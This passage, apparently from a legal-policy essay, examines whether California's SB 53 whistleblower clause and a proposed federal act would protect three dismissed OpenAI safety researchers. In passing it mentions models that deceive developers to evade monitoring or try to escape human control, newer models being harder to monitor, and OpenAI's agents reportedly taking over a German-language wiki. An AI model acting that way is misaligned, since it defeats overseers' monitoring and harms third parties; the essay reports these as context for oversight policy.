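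- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether OpenAI's rules were clear. OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers replied that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule on confidentiality but no settled rule on what its contact person may tell an investigator.

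Later in October, it was reported that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, that were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Redwood and METR had examined OpenAI's records of the breach with the company's permission. Disappearing messages are a poor way to handle sensitive company business, but their use does not show what the three told Greenblatt or whether OpenAI had authorised it.

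### Were they covered employees?

SB 53 applies to OpenAI, and all three worked there during the events in dispute, so the clause's omission of former employees does not matter. They would still have to show that they were responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring and a harmful loss of control.

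Korbak and Balesni almost certainly qualify. Korbak had investigated why OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor, and Balesni had evaluated models for misalignment (goals or behaviour their developers did not intend). Wang is slightly less certain to qualify, because Forlini describes her as a program manager. But according to the letter, she helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It would be hard to argue that this work was unrelated to assessing the risk of serious incidents.

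### Whom did they tell, and what?

Section 1107.1 protects reports only to officials and certain colleagues, so it does not cover reports to METR or Redwood. Before the researchers published their letter, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that disclosures to outside safety organisations were "not protected by any law that I'm aware of". He thought they probably shouldn't be protected, but withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had treated the three fairly.

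OpenAI's invitation to METR does not make Korbak's conversation with an evaluator a protected report, even if he had permission to share what he shared. That permission would mean that he broke no policy and that OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him is wrong. But California employers can generally dismiss people for a bad reason, or for none, as long as the reason is not illegal.

The researchers' own accounts are a poor basis for a claim under SB 53. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for the way he talked to METR, or Balesni for talking too much to safety groups, it punished them for conduct that the clause does not protect. California's lawmakers never adopted the "Right to Warn" letter's idea of a channel to independent experts.

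Bullock's caution about private recipients is reasonable, because an evaluator is not a public body and a company has little control over who hears a secret after an employee has shared it informally. But evaluators may understand a technical warning much better than a prosecutor's office would. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by protecting only reports to evaluators that the developer has already engaged and that have agreed to keep its secrets. That rule might have covered some of Korbak's conversations with METR.

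Managers and senior executives at OpenAI, by contrast, are among the recipients the clause covers. Balesni says he discussed his project with executives and board members. If any of the three lost their job for telling a manager or senior executive about a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53, the clause could apply even if they had also been talking to METR.

The public record contains no report of that kind. The researchers wrote that the most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, and that companies should not make changes that would worsen the problem. This concern is serious because monitoring is one way to catch a model that is trying to escape human control, but it is about the direction of a whole industry. A covered employee would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's own activities posed a specific danger of catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it.

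An employee could more easily report that OpenAI had broken a promise in its published safety framework or misled the public about how well it could monitor a model. The letter contains neither accusation. It describes the three working on safety problems and disagreeing openly with colleagues, but SB 53 does not protect either activity in itself. Wang promptly reported that she had opened the wrong email, but that report concerned an access error, so it would not qualify either.

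California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, also leaves out private evaluators. It does forbid employers from punishing someone because they believe that person may go to the authorities. That could matter here because the attorney general was demanding documents from OpenAI that week. The three did not claim in their letter that this was why they were fired.

### How the burden of proof would work

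Suppose, for illustration, that Balesni had told an executive in September that OpenAI was about to use a model internally without the monitoring its framework required. He would first have to show that the warning more likely than not contributed to his dismissal, though it would not have to be the main reason. His case would be stronger if the dismissal came soon after the warning, or if OpenAI kept colleagues who had shared similar information with outsiders but had given no such warning.

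OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. It would need to produce its policies and its investigation's findings, not just a public statement about "clear policies", and the court would want to know how it had treated other people who broke the same rules. If OpenAI could show that he had sent secret technical details to an outsider without permission, and that it always fired people for this, it would probably win, even if an executive had also resented his warning.

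The deleted messages could complicate that defence. OpenAI might struggle to prove what they contained, and a judge might be suspicious of an employee who had set them to disappear.

The second stage, in which the burden shifts to the company, begins only after an employee has shown that a protected report played a part in the dismissal. If Wang had made such a report and shown this, OpenAI would have to convince the court that it would dismiss an employee for opening one message through access that the company had given her and failed to remove, or prove the further violations it has alleged. So far, the company has not had to explain itself to anyone. Korbak says the only reason for his firing was his contact with METR, so his claim would fail before the second stage.

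An employee with a stronger case could also ask for reinstatement while the lawsuit continued. The judge would have to consider whether the dismissal was likely to deter other covered employees from speaking up. The three researchers described a similar harm in their letter, saying that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. But a court can order reinstatement on that basis only if it has reasonable cause to think the company violated the clause.

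### Official inquiries and the House Democrats' letter

It is unclear whether any of the three has since sued OpenAI or complained to a state agency. Without a court's findings, any view of how SB 53 applies to them depends on what the two sides have said in public.

Two government investigations of OpenAI began at about the time of the dismissals, but neither is known to concern the dismissals. Attorney General Rob Bonta's subpoena was part of his inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and that inquiry led to the lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

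On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's decision to fire "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

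The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers requested by 13 November. OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. It had no legal duty to reply, because individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. A promise to protect people who share safety information would have gone well beyond SB 53, unless OpenAI limited it to information shared with the recipients the law lists.

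In the lawmakers' letter, the most useful example for understanding SB 53 involves two other OpenAI employees, whom the lawmakers did not identify as any of the three. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that these two had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

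Executives are among the people to whom employees can report concerns under SB 53, and poor monitoring during tests could breach a company's safety framework if the company had promised better monitoring in it. If the two employees spoke up after the law took effect in January and had reasonable cause to suspect such a breach, OpenAI could not lawfully have punished them for speaking up. The lawmakers did not allege that OpenAI had done so. But SB 53 did not require the executives to act on the concerns, and the employees would have needed to go to the attorney general to give the state a chance to intervene before July.

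### The argument against self-policing

The dismissals came at an awkward time for OpenAI. On 12 September Altman had promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Journal reported the dismissals two days later.

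*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a Fortune article by Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch, centres on this sequence. Turner is a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. Scorah co-founded Psst, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing, and Koch founded the support group AIWI. They argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and had then reportedly fired people for doing so. They wrote that a company that polices itself "shares only what it wants and hides the rest".

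Their evidence is strongest on disclosure. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language wiki, and the company kept quiet about it until outside investigators discovered it. Nolan reports that OpenAI had known for months, while Turner, Scorah and Koch say only that it kept at least one incident quiet for weeks. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. The three writers also pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and that two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor in OpenAI's own published tests.

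The dismissals are weaker evidence, because a company can give evaluators generous access and still forbid its staff to send them whatever they like by private message. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation and agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which include keeping that commitment and writing clear rules for staff who work with outside groups. Whether it keeps its commitment on evaluators will be better evidence of its intentions than the reasons it has given for the dismissals.

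President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its promises are voluntary, so an employee who sees a company break one generally has no violation of law to report under section 1102.5. A promise becomes legally useful to a whistleblower only if the company includes it in its SB 53 framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk while claiming to keep it.

Legally requiring AI labs to admit outside auditors would address the dispute more directly than a wider whistleblower clause. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. If auditors had their own right to see test results and incident records, they would depend less on what an individual employee felt free to tell them, and that employee would have less reason to wonder which conversations the company allowed.

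### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Whistleblower advocates' main hope in Congress is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect more people than SB 53 and let them report more kinds of problems to a wider range of officials.

| | SB 53, section 1107.1 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
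| Who has protection | Covered employees of frontier developers | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Which dangers they may report | A specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk | A failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
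| Which breaches they may report | SB 53 | Federal law, where the breach involves AI |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or certain people inside the company |
| Main remedies | Temporary or preliminary court orders; lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

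The bill has no threshold of 50 deaths, so the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have had an easier test to meet. It would clearly protect someone who sent evidence to Casar, who, as a member of Congress, might not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. A specialist at an outside testing firm might still have difficulty qualifying for protection if a court saw the specialist as a contractor's employee rather than a contractor.

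Despite its breadth, the federal bill would have helped the three researchers only if they had also raised a protected concern inside OpenAI or with the government, because it does not list private evaluators as recipients either. If they had, its lower threshold and larger remedies would have given them a much better claim.

Neither chamber of Congress is known to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

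### Why whistleblowers need the state laws

Some supporters of a national AI law want it to preempt, or displace, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so displacing SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

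One possible compromise would give AI workers federal whistleblower protection in return for ending state AI laws. Whistleblower groups that refuse this trade have a practical reason. Grassley's bill protects people who report breaches of federal law, but Congress has imposed few safety duties on AI developers. Most of the duties an insider could see a company neglect, such as following its published framework or reporting a serious incident on time, come from California's law. New York's duties will begin in January 2027.

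An engineer who knows that a company has secretly skipped a test its framework requires can now report a breach of SB 53 and show the attorney general the relevant page of the framework. If Congress displaced SB 53 and passed only Grassley's bill, skipping the test might not break any law. The engineer would have to argue that skipping it amounted to a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which is much harder to show when nobody has run the test that would reveal the danger. The attorney general would also lose the power to fine the company for skipping the test.

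The industry's case for one national rule rests on the arguments Jason Kwon made against SB 1047, federal expertise and competition with China. There is also a case for it from the employee's point of view, because employees should not need an employment lawyer to find out which warnings are safe to give. An engineer in New York can report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety that falls far short of a catastrophe, but usually has to tell the employer first. A safety researcher in California can go straight to the attorney general, but only if they fear a catastrophe. A colleague doing the same work in a third state may have neither right.

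This is a good argument for a federal law, but not for overriding the state laws before Congress has replaced the duties they impose. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, as it has often done in employment law. If it wanted a single rule, it could combine Grassley's protections with disclosure duties at least as strong as California's. Employees in every state could then safely report violations of specific duties.
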